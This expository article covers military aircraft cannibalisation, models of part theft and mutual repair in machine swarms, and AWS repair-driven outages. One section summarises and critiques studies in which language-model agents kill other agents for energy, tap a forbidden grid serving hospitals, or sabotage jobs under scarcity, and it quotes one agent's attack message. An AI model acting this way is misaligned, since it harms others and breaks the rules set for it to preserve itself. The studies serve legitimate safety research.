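Cannibalisation takes longer than a normal repair because it has four steps instead of two. In a normal repair, a mechanic removes the failed part and fits a new one. In a cannibalisation, the mechanic also has to remove the good part from the donor and later fit a replacement there. In fiscal 2000, each cannibalisation added about 5.2 hours of work in the Navy and about 7.2 in the Air Force. A swarm of machines with no outside supply of parts would skip the last step, which would save labour but leave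 the donor permanently out of service.

The true totals were probably higher. A Navy group noted in 1998 that as many as half of the Navy's cannibalisations might go unreported. If half did, the two services together carried out about 1.3 million. Air Force auditors found that technicians there did not always report them either. The Army kept no overall count and required reports only for selected components, which made up less than 4% of its aviation repair parts.

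Some aircraft types depended on cannibalisation far more than others. In fiscal 2000, the Air Force averaged 11.6 cannibalisations per 100 sorties (a sortie is one take-off and landing). For the B-1B and B-52H bombers and two versions of the C-5 transport, the rates ranged from 30 to 85.

Cannibalisation also damaged aircraft. To remove a certain cockpit gauge, mechanics also have to remove its wiring, which wears out after several removals. Mechanics often rushed, which raised the risk of damage. A used part also has less life left than a new one, so the repaired aircraft may soon break down again. GAO had only anecdotal evidence of how often such damage occurred, so its findings give no real value for the 0.1 in the ten-machine example.

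Mechanics once removed or reinstalled a component of the radar-jamming system on EA-6B aircraft 16 times in six days, moving it among four aircraft. Each move may have made sense when a particular aircraft had to fly, but every removal and reinstallation took labour and risked damaging the component.

Mechanics also cannibalised for reasons other than shortage. Because they lacked test equipment or training, they sometimes looked for a fault by replacing a suspect part with a working one to see if the problem disappeared. They also took parts from a nearby aircraft when that was faster than waiting for the supply system to deliver a spare from across the base or town. A Navy study group estimated that these slow deliveries might account for as many as half of the Navy's cannibalisations. Faster local delivery might have prevented those, but more spares would not have.

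### When a donor becomes a hulk

The Air Force and the Navy both advised their units not to ground a cannibalised aircraft for more than 30 consecutive days. GAO found many that had been grounded for much longer. One Navy aircraft had not flown for more than 300 days and lacked 111 parts. The officer responsible estimated that it would take over 1,000 hours of work to get it flying again. An Air Force C-5 lacked 136 parts, 47 of which had gone to make another cannibalised aircraft operational.

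The worst cases were four F/A-18 fighters that had lost so many parts that people called them the "wind chimes". When the Navy moved them to a depot in July 2000, they had gone 903 to 1,756 days without flying. One had been missing over 400 parts, and the depot estimated that reassembling it would cost about $568,000, even if its squadron supplied all the missing and failed parts. The other three were still waiting for funds in May 2001.

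A hulk like this is the natural result of concentrating shortages in one machine, and in a closed stock it is the best outcome for the group. The empty frame in the ten-machine example is no loss, since no arrangement of the parts could have made a tenth machine work. The Navy, by contrast, could order new parts and owned the aircraft as a long-term asset, so every part taken added to a bill it would later have to pay or write off. Taking another part from an aircraft that has already lost a hundred is also easier to justify than starting on an intact one. Doing so helps the rest of the fleet now but further delays the donor's return to service.

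Designating donors and limiting how long each one serves prevents this build-up. The Nottingham paper describes the practice as widespread in US military fleets, usually with one donor per fleet. It also notes that Air Force units must report a donor grounded for too long, known as a "hangar queen", up the chain of command, and that such an aircraft counts against the unit's rating. At two bases, in Virginia and Alaska, the Air Force centralised the work, with squadrons taking turns to provide a donor aircraft and a group of mechanics. GAO reports that this reduced the number of cannibalised aircraft, the time they stayed cannibalised and the number of people doing the work, but it gives no figures.

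Rotation also spreads the burden among squadrons. When a commander orders one squadron to give parts to others, that squadron loses some of its own readiness to improve theirs. GAO describes a Navy squadron that was less than 30 days from a major exercise when 6 of its 13 aircraft had not flown for at least 30 days. Two of those six could not fly because the wing, the larger unit above the squadron, had sent parts to other squadrons. The decision may still have been right for the wing as a whole, depending on how many aircraft the parts repaired elsewhere.

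### The services' defence

The services agreed that cannibalisation was not a preferred practice, but believed it helped them carry out their missions. Officials claimed that they had to cannibalise whenever the supply system could not provide a part where and when they needed it. Their best evidence was a 1987 Army experiment with similar helicopter units. When the units had to stop cannibalising, their readiness rates fell by more than 25%, then returned to their previous levels when cannibalisation resumed.

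This is the only controlled test on a real fleet that GAO describes, and the recovery makes it fairly convincing. Its result points in the same direction as those of CNA and Nottingham. But the units had the same supply of parts as before the ban, so the test cannot show how they would have done with more spares, faster deliveries or better fault-finding equipment. The readiness rate also does not include the mechanics' extra hours. The Army never repeated the test, although a study it commissioned in 1999 relied on the result to conclude that readiness would suffer without cannibalisation. The same study found that many maintenance officers thought the practice caused as many problems as it solved.

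GAO's main criticism was that the services treated cannibalisation only as a symptom of the spares shortage. They had therefore not measured it properly or looked closely at its other causes, and could not say what the alternatives would cost. GAO considered the extra labour the most serious effect. Over half of aircraft maintenance staff reported working more than 50 hours a week, without overtime pay. The Navy's inspector general found that cannibalisation had a "huge" effect on morale. If tired mechanics leave, the fleet loses skills it needs to find faults without swapping parts, and cannibalisation may increase. GAO documented the overwork and the lack of training but did not show that one led to the other.

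Readiness targets gave units a strong reason to keep cannibalising aircraft. Maintenance staff told GAO they would do whatever was necessary to keep readiness ratings high, including routine cannibalisation. The ratings measure how many aircraft can fly today, but not how much repeated removals shorten a part's life or how many hours it will take to rebuild a donor. Hoover and colleagues wrote that cannibalisation is often necessary and can even save money, and is a serious problem only when it happens too often or in the wrong situation. They suggested that planners estimate a "natural" rate and budget for it, but they did not calculate one.

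### Shortage without blame

Low readiness alone is not evidence of harmful cannibalisation, as a more recent case shows. According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), US F-35 fighters could fly at least one of their missions 67% of the time in fiscal year 2021 and 44% of the time in fiscal year 2025. They could perform all their missions 38% of the time in 2021 and 25% in 2025. Over the same period the fleet grew from about 450 aircraft to more than 800.

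GAO attributes this fall to causes other than cannibalisation, including too few spare parts, slow depot repairs, corrosion, and new aircraft that arrived unable to fly missions because of software delays. The office that manages the programme underestimated how many spares the fleet would need. It now wants about $13.7 billion more than previously planned through fiscal 2031, over half of it for parts and repair materials. It aims to have aircraft able to fly at least one mission 80% of the time by 2030.

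More money may not fix every shortage. In 2025 the main contractor, Lockheed Martin, studied whether suppliers had the capacity to meet demand. They did for 95% of parts, though Lockheed Martin officials said the supply of those parts still fell short because the programme had not fully funded parts in previous years. Suppliers lacked the capacity to meet demand for another 48 parts, about 2% of the total. GAO had earlier identified some of these, such as the canopy, as leading reasons aircraft could not fly. Such a shortage limits what cannibalisation can do, because if ten aircraft each lack only a canopy, none of them can supply one to the others.

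The department also lacks the information it needs to allocate its parts well. GAO reports that the department has no records of how many F-35 parts it has bought or where all of them are. It therefore risks buying parts it already owns, and a mechanic might strip an aircraft for a part that is sitting in a warehouse.

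## When each machine repairs itself at its neighbours' expense

In an aircraft fleet, someone decides when to strip one aircraft for parts to keep the others flying. In a robot swarm without a central controller, each machine might only follow a rule such as "if a part is missing, take it from the nearest working machine". The rule makes sense for the machine taking the part, which may be running again within a day instead of waiting weeks for a delivery. But the donor now lacks that part and, under the same rule, will take a replacement from the nearest working machine.

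### How thefts multiply a shortage

A small model with invented numbers illustrates what happens next. It is not a published result. Each machine needs one part of a certain type. Parts break, and new ones arrive slowly from outside. A machine that lacks its part tries to take one from a working neighbour. "Theft" is a convenient word for this, though it implies no motive.

Theft never reduces the number of deficits. As in the ten-machine example, a successful theft only moves the deficit to the machine that lost the part, and a botched one ruins the part and leaves both machines with a deficit.

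Suppose that *D* machines lack the part and that *f* more parts fail each day. Fresh parts fill each deficit at a daily rate *m*. Machines attempt *k* thefts per deficit per day, and each attempt has a chance *d* of ruining the part. While working donors are plentiful, the number of deficits changes each day by

*f* + (*kd* − *m*) × *D*

This example assumes one failure a day, one attempted theft per deficit per day and a 5% chance that each attempt ruins the part. If *m* is 0.10, a fresh part takes ten days to arrive on average, and the number of deficits settles at 1 / (0.10 − 0.05) = 20. Without theft, it would settle at 1 / 0.10 = 10. Theft therefore doubles the shortage, even though 95% of attempts succeed.

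If *m* falls to 0.04, which means an average wait of 25 days for a delivery, botched thefts create deficits faster than deliveries fill them. A fleet that starts with no deficits has about 35 after 30 days and about 172 after 100, and the number keeps growing until donors run out. Without theft, the number would level off at 25.

The turning point comes when *m* equals *kd*. While a deficit waits for a fresh part, it passes from machine to machine and causes *k*/*m* attempted thefts on average, which ruin *kd*/*m* parts. That is half a part when *m* is 0.10 and 1.25 parts when *m* is 0.04. At 0.04, each deficit therefore creates more than one new deficit before a delivery ends it. If machines tried to steal only every other day, the 1.25 would fall to about 0.63, and the number of deficits would stop growing and settle at about 67, which is still far more than 25.

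Even in the stable case, no machine would gain by giving up theft on its own. In the model, with a fleet of 200 machines and *m* at 0.10, a machine spends the following shares of its time out of service.

| | All the others wait for deliveries | All the others steal |
|---|---|---|
| This machine waits | 5% | 54% |
| This machine steals | 0.5% | 10% |

If every machine waits, each one breaks down about every 190 days and then waits ten days for a part. If every machine steals, each one loses its part about every 8.6 days, nearly always to theft, and replaces it within a day or so. A machine that waited while the others stole would lose its part just as often but wait ten days for each replacement. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each machine does better by stealing whatever the others do, but they all do worse when they all steal than when they all wait.

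Deliveries in the model increase with the number of deficits, which is an optimistic assumption. If no more than two parts could arrive each day, they would cover the one new failure and the parts that botched thefts ruin only while there were fewer than 20 deficits. With more than 20, the shortage would grow, so a fleet that had coped for months could start to decline after one bad week.

The formula also stops working when donors become scarce. Suppose only working machines can break down, and each theft attempt in the fleet of 200 reaches a random machine and fails harmlessly if that machine is already broken. With *m* at 0.04, the shortage would level off at about 74 deficits, compared with about 22 without theft. But if thieves could always find the nearest working machine, almost the whole fleet would stop.

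Other omissions make theft look less harmful in some ways and more harmful in others. The model ignores the time a thief spends travelling and dismantling, and the wear on a part that has been moved between machines many times, both of which would make theft more harmful. It also has only one type of part and no hulks in which to concentrate the shortages, and its machines can't defend themselves or learn that their neighbours steal.

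### Why a node would repair its neighbour

A machine can also harm its group by not helping the others. Ishida's *Incentives for Repair in Self-Repair Networks* studies this with computers in mind. The nodes of the network can repair one another by changing each other's contents, and the aim is to clear the network of faults. The simplest version has two nodes, and each either repairs the other or does not.

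Repairing takes effort that a node could use for its own work. If the payoff counts only this effort, *c*, a node that repairs scores −*c* and a node that does not scores 0. (These payoffs are a simplification, not Ishida's own.) A node therefore scores higher by not repairing, whatever the other node does. If neither repairs, neither can raise its score by changing its behaviour alone, so the two are in a Nash equilibrium. A node that fails then stays faulty.

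This result still holds if each node also gains some benefit *b* when the other repairs it. Both would be better off if both repaired, with each scoring *b* − *c*, but each could still save *c* by leaving the work to the other.

Ishida found that the nodes may cooperate, under certain conditions, if their payoff also includes the system's reliability. With two nodes, if a node scores an extra *r* when its neighbour works, it gains by repairing that neighbour whenever *r* is greater than *c*. According to Ishida, the incentive is even stronger if the payoff includes a measure of the whole system, such as its availability (the share of time for which it works).

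In *A systemic payoff in a self-repairing network*, Tokumitsu and Ishida (2012) developed this idea for larger networks. Under a systemic payoff, an agent's score is its own payoff plus its neighbours' payoffs. With two agents, a repair costs the repairer *c* and gives the other *b*, so it adds *b* − *c* to the repairer's score. Repairing is then the better choice whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, even if the neighbour does nothing in return. Earlier work had shown that this payoff could make selfish agents cooperate. Tokumitsu and Ishida added the effect of distance between agents and tested the result in simulations.

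The payoff could also give less weight to a neighbour's score than to the agent's own. If the weight is *w*, repairing a neighbour raises the agent's payoff when *wb* is greater than *c*. If *b* is ten times *c*, for example, any weight above 0.1 is enough. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, under which an animal's help to a relative can evolve if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds the cost to the helper.

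Theft of a physical part is much harder to discourage in this way. A node that repairs another by copying software keeps its own copy, whereas a motor can only be in one robot at a time. In the model above, a thief has a 95% chance of gaining a working part, and the donor is certain to lose one. If a working part is worth 1 to either machine, a theft changes the thief's weighted score by 0.95 − *w*. Theft therefore raises the score whenever *w* is below 0.95, so a machine would have to value its neighbour's operation almost as highly as its own before it stopped gaining from theft. A payoff that produces plenty of mutual repair could therefore fail to reduce theft.

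If a systemic payoff counts only nearby machines, or gives distant ones less weight, a machine can raise its score by taking parts from further away. The payoff would then move the thefts to the edge of the neighbourhood, unless the journey lowered the machine's score by more than the part raised it. The designer also has to build the payoff in, so it doesn't restrain a machine from another maker that acts only on its own score.

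### When a machine depends on its neighbours

Self-interest can be enough to make one machine repair another if its own work depends on that machine. Bakker, Everett and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Modelling Cooperation in Network Games with Spatio-Temporal Complexity*, using simulated agents that learned by trial and error. Four agents each run a station along a supply chain. Items enter at one end and stop at every station until its owner processes them, which earns the owner a point. After each item, the station has a 25% chance of breaking down, and it takes two agents to repair it. An agent that helps another has to leave its own station and may miss items there.

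The agents learned to help each other even though none was rewarded for it. In a typical run, agent 2 learned to repair station 1 because station 2 received nothing when station 1 was broken. Agent 1, at the head of the chain, did not need station 2 for its supply, but it learned to repair station 2 because agent 2 had a reason to keep station 1 running only while station 2 worked. Agents 3 and 4 later formed a similar pair.

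Bakker and colleagues found that the agents had learned to return help rather than give it unconditionally. When the researchers replaced agent 3 with one that had never learned to help, because it had trained with stations that quickly repaired themselves, agent 4 stopped repairing station 3, even though agent 4's own supply passed through that station.

Which agents received help depended on the layout of the chain. In one version, the chain split after station 1 into one branch with one station and another with two. The agent alone on its branch earned about 4 points per episode, because no other agent had a strong reason to repair its station. The two agents on the other branch earned about 56 and 49. In another version, the chain split after station 2. The first two agents earned 136 and 117 points, while the two at the ends of the branches, who did not depend on each other, earned fewer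 than 10 each.

When stations could also repair themselves, the agents returned each other's help less, and the group did not earn significantly more reward. The remaining help went mainly to stations further up the chain. Agents that always worked at the same station during training did not learn to help at all, apparently because they settled for the few points they could earn by standing still. Bakker and colleagues do not expect these conclusions to hold generally. Their agents also exchanged time and effort rather than parts.

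The logic applies to parts too, at least for a machine that can anticipate the consequences. A robot that took the motor from a neighbour that supplies it with ore would halt its own work, but it would lose nothing by stripping a machine whose output it never uses. Dependence therefore protects only some machines, and the most exposed are those whose work is useful to the group as a whole but to no machine nearby.

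### Language models that can attack each other

Designers choose the payoffs in these games, but they might not set explicit payoffs for a swarm whose machines ran on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested how agents run by these models behave when they can kill one another for energy.

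The study adapted Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. In the new version, each agent is a language model that receives a written description of its surroundings and replies with an action. The grid is 30 by 30 squares. Moving uses 2 units of energy and staying put uses 1, while a square with an energy source gives 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can also share energy, send messages, use 150 units to produce a new agent, or kill another agent and take its energy. The instructions explain these rules but give the agents no goal, not even survival.

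When energy was available, agents based on most models did not attack. Masumori and Ikegami ran groups of up to 60 agents for 1,000 steps. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally. Those based on Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash also attacked, but tended to share less when they attacked more. Masumori and Ikegami report these attacks over time and give no overall rate to compare with the one under scarcity.

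In the scarcity test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. An attacker could take the other agent's remaining energy, but this would keep it alive for at most 20 more steps. In a separate test, Masumori and Ikegami told a single agent to fetch treasure that lay beyond a lethal poison zone. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each behaviour occurred.

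| Model | Attacked under scarcity | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared under scarcity | Followed the order into poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 16.7 | 0 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 100 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83.3 | 33.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
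| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 83.3 |

Three of the eight models attacked. One agent first messaged its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

These percentages probably come from very few trials. Masumori and Ikegami do not state the number, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and their averages for sharing also fit six trials per condition. GPT-4o's 83.3% would then be five attacks in six trials, which is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to nearly 100%. A model with no attacks in six trials could still have a true rate of over 40%. All eight models are also old by now, so the rates are a poor guide to current models.

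Masumori and Ikegami see the results as the first empirical evidence of "genuine survival instincts" in such agents. But the models may be imitating familiar stories or games. Their training text is full of castaways, duels and survival contests, and they are given strong cues in the instructions, which include that an agent will "die" without energy and can "attack and kill" others to get theirs. The researchers found similar behaviour with milder wording, such as "attack" alone. But a scene in which two starving strangers have the option of attacking may suggest a familiar plot even with the milder wording.

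The game test was meant to address this. It added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", and GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7%. Masumori and Ikegami take the fall to suggest that the original attacks reflected a real survival instinct and not strategic play. Imitation would explain the fall just as well, because the added sentence changes what kind of story the model is continuing. With six trials in each condition, a gap this large would also arise by chance about 8% of the time if the sentence had no effect. The Gemini results don't show which explanation is right. Gemini-2.5-Pro attacked equally often with and without the sentence. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the paper's table shows no attacks in the game condition, but its text reports none in the default condition instead.

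The results of the poison test are also hard to explain by a single survival instinct. Gemini-2.5-Pro killed for energy in half its trials but walked into the poison every time it was told to. Claude-3.5-Haiku gave its energy away in most trials but usually refused to enter the poison. If one instinct caused both the attacks and the refusals, the models that attacked should also have avoided the poison, but only GPT-4o did both.

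Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to survival reasoning in human writing, and leave open whether it is real goal formation or "sophisticated pattern matching". The donor loses its energy either way, but the answer matters for predicting behaviour. If the machines are following familiar stories, their behaviour could change with the wording of the task, and a repair robot whose instructions read like a maintenance manual might behave quite differently from an agent told that it can kill.

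### Related tests

No direct replication of the experiment appears to have been published, but two other teams have run related tests. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) placed four copies of the same model in a simulated building, where they had to survive for 13 turns on limited power. The agents could draw on a shared battery, give power to each other, or tap a grid that supplied hospitals and homes. Their instructions described using the grid as forbidden and a major ethical violation.

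Across 11 models and 570 runs, scarcity substantially increased use of the forbidden grid in nearly half the models. Some used it often even when they had enough power to survive without it, while Claude-3.5-Haiku almost never did, just as it made no attacks in the Sugarscape test. The agents hardly ever shared power. In the scarcest condition, the shared battery held enough for all four to survive on equal shares. Agents that obeyed the rule survived only about half the time, although Mohammadi and Yavari calculate that all of them could have survived by cooperating. The results support the claim that scarcity makes some models take what they should not. But the victims were humans outside the simulation, not other agents, and the agents had survival as an explicit goal.

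In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) set up five small open models as agents that lost energy for every word they generated and earned it by answering exam questions. Larger models lost more energy per word. An agent with no energy shut down until another donated some. The researchers told the agents to maximize either their own energy or the group's total.

In one version, an agent could spend 10 units to sabotage a job so that no agent earned anything from it. Only one of the five agents did this, four times across all the runs, and only when its goal was its own energy. The rarity of sabotage is weak evidence against a general tendency to harm others, because even a purely selfish agent had little reason to use it. Unlike an attack in Sugarscape, sabotage gave the agent no energy.

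The change of goal had a much larger effect. In the main experiment, agents that pursued their own energy never donated. With the group goal, donations made up 29% of one small model's actions, and nearly all of the group's donations went to the two largest models after they had shut down. Those two earned less than half a unit of energy for every unit they used. Donating weakened the donors, and two of the three small models, which had always survived under the selfish goal, now sometimes shut down. No agent earned as much energy as it used. The agents had the right goal but misjudged where energy would do the most good, and a machine pursuing a systemic payoff could make the same mistake with its spare parts.

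## Repair that spreads faults or exhausts the system

Repair can wreck a group of machines even if none of them gains at the others' expense. A machine with an undetected fault may pass it on to every machine it repairs. Or so many machines may start repairs at once that they use up the capacity they all need to finish. The evidence on spreading faults comes from mathematical models. Exhausted capacity has repeatedly shut down large computer systems, and their operators have published detailed accounts.

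### Copying a fault instead of curing it

One machine can repair another's software by overwriting it with a copy of its own. If that copy is faulty, it replaces good software with bad, and the "repaired" machine can then pass the fault on to others in the same way.

In *A Critical Phenomenon in a Self-Repair Network by Mutual Copying*, Ishida (2005) studied this danger in a network whose nodes are each either normal or faulty and repair their neighbours by copying. The network is a probabilistic cellular automaton, in which each node's next state depends partly on chance and partly on its neighbours' states. Ishida found that mutual copying, which he called a "double-edged sword", can eliminate the faulty nodes on one side of a critical point and cause an outbreak of them on the other.

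*Affinity Classification Problem by Stochastic Cellular Automata* (2022) reports a similarly sharp change in another model of self-healing. Sick cells in healthy surroundings may recover, while some healthy cells in sick surroundings fall ill. Raising one parameter from 0.675 to 0.68, with the other settings unchanged, could change the final state from all healthy to all sick.

A simplified average model shows how such a threshold can arise. It is not Ishida's own model, because it ignores the layout of the network and lets any node copy itself to any other. Let *x* be the share of nodes that are faulty. Healthy nodes develop new faults at rate *e*, and every node copies itself to a random other node at rate *r*. A healthy copier cures a faulty node with probability *a*, and a faulty copier infects a healthy node with probability *b*. The faulty share then changes at the rate

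*e*(1 − *x*) − *rax*(1 − *x*) + *rbx*(1 − *x*) = (1 − *x*)(*e* − *r*(*a* − *b*)*x*)

The terms on the left are new faults, cures and infections. If the network settles with some nodes still healthy, the faulty share is *e* / (*r*(*a* − *b*)).

Suppose each node copies itself once a day, healthy nodes develop faults at a rate of 5% a day, and healthy copiers cure 90% of the faulty nodes they copy to. If faulty copiers infect 40% of the healthy nodes they copy to, the network settles with 10% of its nodes faulty. If they infect 80%, half the nodes are faulty, and at 84% about five in six are. At 85% or more, every node ends up faulty. At 86%, for example, healthy copiers are still slightly better at curing than faulty ones are at infecting, but the margin of 4 percentage points is too small to offset the 5% daily rate of new faults.

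Once every node is faulty, there is no healthy one to copy from. The network would then need a clean copy from outside, even if whatever made *b* so high were corrected. Faster copying lowers the faulty share if *a* is greater than *b*, but speeds up the spread of faults if *b* is greater.

The model also shows why a partly failed machine can do more harm than a dead one. A dead machine copies nothing, so *b* is zero, and the faulty share in the example falls below 6%.

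### Health as the infection

In *Epidemic models and a self-repairing network with a simple lattice*, Aoki and Ishida (2008) compared the copying network with epidemic models such as the SIS model, in which people can catch a disease again after recovering. They found that the network behaves like an epidemic model only "in some restricted situations".

The average model exactly matches the SIS model of disease, with health in place of infection. Health spreads by contact at a net rate of *r*(*a* − *b*), and nodes lose it at rate *e*. A disease persists in the SIS model only if it spreads faster than people recover, so health persists here only if *r*(*a* − *b*) is greater than *e*. *Dynamics of Self-Repair Networks of Several Types* (Ishida, 2015) also treats the cleaning of a network as the spread of the normal state.

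This makes small teams vulnerable to total failure. In the standard SIS model on any finite network, the disease eventually dies out because chance removes the last case (Van Mieghem, 2020). In the copying model, chance eventually removes the last healthy node instead, even if the average share of healthy nodes is high. With the values that keep 90% healthy on average, the expected time until all are faulty is about four months for five nodes and nearly three years for ten. It would be far longer in a large network. Van Mieghem studied a version in which nodes can also become infected without contact, so the disease can always return. Similarly, a repair team can always restore a healthy node if it has a clean backup that no member can overwrite.

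A node could also check its neighbour before copying. *Self-Repair Networks and the Self-Recognition Model* (Ishida, 2015) reports that repair generally works better with such checks than without them, but that they sometimes hamper cleaning and have a best frequency. The average model suggests one possible reason. If checks halved the copying rate but cut *b* from 0.86 to 0.4, a network that would have failed completely would settle with 20% of its nodes faulty. But if *b* was already 0.4 and the checks cut it only to 0.3, the faulty share would rise from 10% to about 17%, because the lost copying would matter more than the avoided infections.

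If nodes repaired only themselves, they would not infect each other. But a node with a bad copy could no longer get a good one from a neighbour, which is the main advantage of mutual repair.

### Amazon's storage outage of April 2011

Repair can also fail when the copies are good but there is nowhere to put them. This happened in April 2011 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing and storage to other organisations. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption* (2011) describes the failure.

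AWS's customers store data on "volumes", which work like disks. The system keeps copies of each volume on several servers, or nodes. If a node loses contact with another node that holds a copy, it treats that node as failed. It then looks for a node with free space and copies the data there, which AWS calls re-mirroring. Finding space normally takes milliseconds. The volume is "stuck", meaning the customer's programs cannot read or write it, until the system has settled which copy is the main one.

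At 12:47 a.m. on 21 April, during an upgrade in one part of AWS's eastern US region, known as an Availability Zone, engineers mistakenly sent traffic onto a backup network that was too small for it. Many nodes lost contact with all the others. When the engineers reversed the change, the reconnected nodes all began searching for space for new copies of their data. They quickly used up the free space, and the nodes that had found none kept searching. To protect the data, nodes also kept their old copies until another node confirmed that it had taken over, so the old copies still occupied space. Soon about 13% of the volumes in the zone were stuck.

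The searching then made the shortage worse. Nodes retried too quickly, and the large number of connections exposed a rare bug that crashed nodes when they closed many requests at once. Each crash left more volumes without a copy, which led to more searching and more crashes. The crashes left another 5% of the zone's volumes stuck, but others found space in the meantime, so the share that was stuck was still about 13% when the cluster stopped getting worse.

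The trouble also spread to healthy zones through the control plane, the shared software that handles customers' requests to create and attach volumes. Requests to the failing cluster waited so long that they used up the control plane's capacity. AWS blocked new volumes in the affected zone, and the other zones recovered within ten minutes. A few hours later, the crashes caused so many conflicts over which copy was the main one that they overloaded the control plane again. AWS began disconnecting the control plane from the cluster at 8:20 a.m. At 11:30 a.m., nearly eleven hours after the original mistake, engineers found a way to stop the nodes from contacting others that had no free space.

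The original mistake was a network fault, and correcting it restored contact with the copies, most of which had presumably survived. The storm came from a repair rule that treated lost contact as lost data. The rule had worked well for isolated failures, when one node looked for space in a cluster that had plenty.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes this pattern in general terms. In a metastable failure, a trigger overloads a system and sets off extra work, which keeps the system overloaded after the trigger has gone. The most familiar kind is a retry storm. A program that gets no answer in time sends its request again, which helps if the first request was lost. But if the server is slow, the repeats make it slower, so more requests time out and more programs send repeats.

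The engineer Marc Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well. The paper did add a common description for outages that engineers had called by many different names.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, turned the description into a rule for how much load is safe. If overload can multiply the work by at most *w*₁ and divide the system's capacity by at most *w*₂, the system always recovers once the trigger is gone, provided that

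normal load < normal capacity / (*w*₁ × *w*₂)

Suppose a server can handle 300 requests a second and clients may retry each request twice. Retries can at most triple the load, so the server is safe below 100 requests a second. If overload could also halve its capacity, the limit would be 50. With no cap on retries, this calculation cannot guarantee that any load is safe. Above the limit, the system is "vulnerable". It may run for years without trouble, but a large enough trigger can cause a failure from which it does not recover on its own.

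Huang and colleagues used a database kept on three servers to show that a small difference can decide whether a system recovers. Clients that got no answer within three seconds retried up to four times. The researchers briefly cut the main server's processing power and then restored it.

| Normal load (requests per second) | Processing power removed | Duration of cut | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6,200 | 78% | 10 seconds | Recovered |
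| About 6,200 | 80% | 9 seconds | Recovered |
| About 6,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | Did not recover |
| About 4,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | Recovered |

In the run that failed, retries pushed traffic to about 20,000 requests a second, while successful requests fell to about 600. The researchers ran each test for 500 seconds to rule out a late recovery. Four runs are too few to locate the boundary precisely, but they show that an extra second of disruption can turn a brief delay into a lasting failure.

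Maintenance can sustain an overload too. At Twitter, a load test on a busy day left one service with a long queue of jobs. The longer queue created more work for the routine that clears unused memory, which slowed the jobs and lengthened the queue further. Operators reduced the load in several steps. Even when the load was more than 20% below its level before the peak, the queue was still over 50% longer than it had been then, and the success rate was falling. The service recovered only after a restart.

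Another case in the survey comes closer to mutual repair. In 2017, the operators of an Apache Cassandra database restarted its servers one after another for maintenance. The other servers had to send each restarted server the data it had missed while also doing its share of the work. This caused an overload that sustained itself until the operators switched off a feature so that the servers could rejoin.

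Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures, including the AWS outage of 2011. Retries sustained more than half of them. Engineers' errors or hidden bugs helped trigger about 45%, and the longest failure lasted over three days. At least four of AWS's 15 major outages in a decade were metastable. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes metastability as rare in general but surprisingly common in widely reported cloud outages.

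These figures are weak evidence of how often automatic recovery does harm overall, because companies publish reports on severe outages, not on the many times a retry or a new copy solves a problem. Some reports were also so vague that Huang and colleagues marked the incident only as a plausible case.

### The backlog of October 2025

In a more recent AWS outage, recovery took much longer than repairing the original fault. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the trigger to the software that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Three copies of this software ran independently so that one could keep working if another failed. On 19 October, one copy fell far behind and overwrote the newest set of addresses with a much older one. Another copy then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the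 database with no address. The automation could not correct this, so engineers had to fix it by hand. They restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m. on 20 October, two hours and 37 minutes after the failure began.

New virtual machines did not start normally again until 1:50 p.m., more than eleven hours later, mainly because work had piled up. A management program tracks AWS's physical servers through leases that it must renew every few minutes, and the renewals depended on the database. Virtual machines that were already running kept running, but a server whose lease had expired could not host new ones. Once the database returned, the program tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out before it could complete them. It put them back in the queue and fell further behind. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m.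 they restricted incoming work and began restarting selected hosts of the management program to empty their queues. By 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again.

That moved the backlog to the next system, which sends network settings to new machines. That system fell behind, so new machines started without working connections, and delays did not return to normal until 10:36 a.m. Meanwhile, an automatic health check system was putting some of those machines into service too early. Although healthy, these machines failed one check and passed the next, so the health check system repeatedly removed and returned them. The extra checks overloaded it, which triggered another safeguard that took more capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched that safeguard off, and the connection errors stopped.

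Some clusters of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, also got stuck because of their own repair process. When a cluster's credentials expired, automation tried to replace the underlying machines. No replacements could start, so the clusters stayed unavailable, some until 4:05 a.m. the following day.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* criticises the summary for overlooking why the outage took so long to resolve. The summary explains the backlogs, but not why such an important system had no procedure for recovering from the loss of its leases on this scale. Like the 2011 account, the summary is AWS's description of its own failure.

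### Limits on repair and what they cost

After the 2011 outage, AWS decided that nodes should wait longer between searches and first try to reconnect to their old partners. But if a volume's partner really has failed, waiting leaves the volume without a full set of copies for longer, and a second failure in that time could destroy its data. Huang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in how long a program waits before treating a request as failed. In tests with a website and its cache, a two-second wait made lasting overload less likely than a one-second wait, but also delayed detection of real failures.

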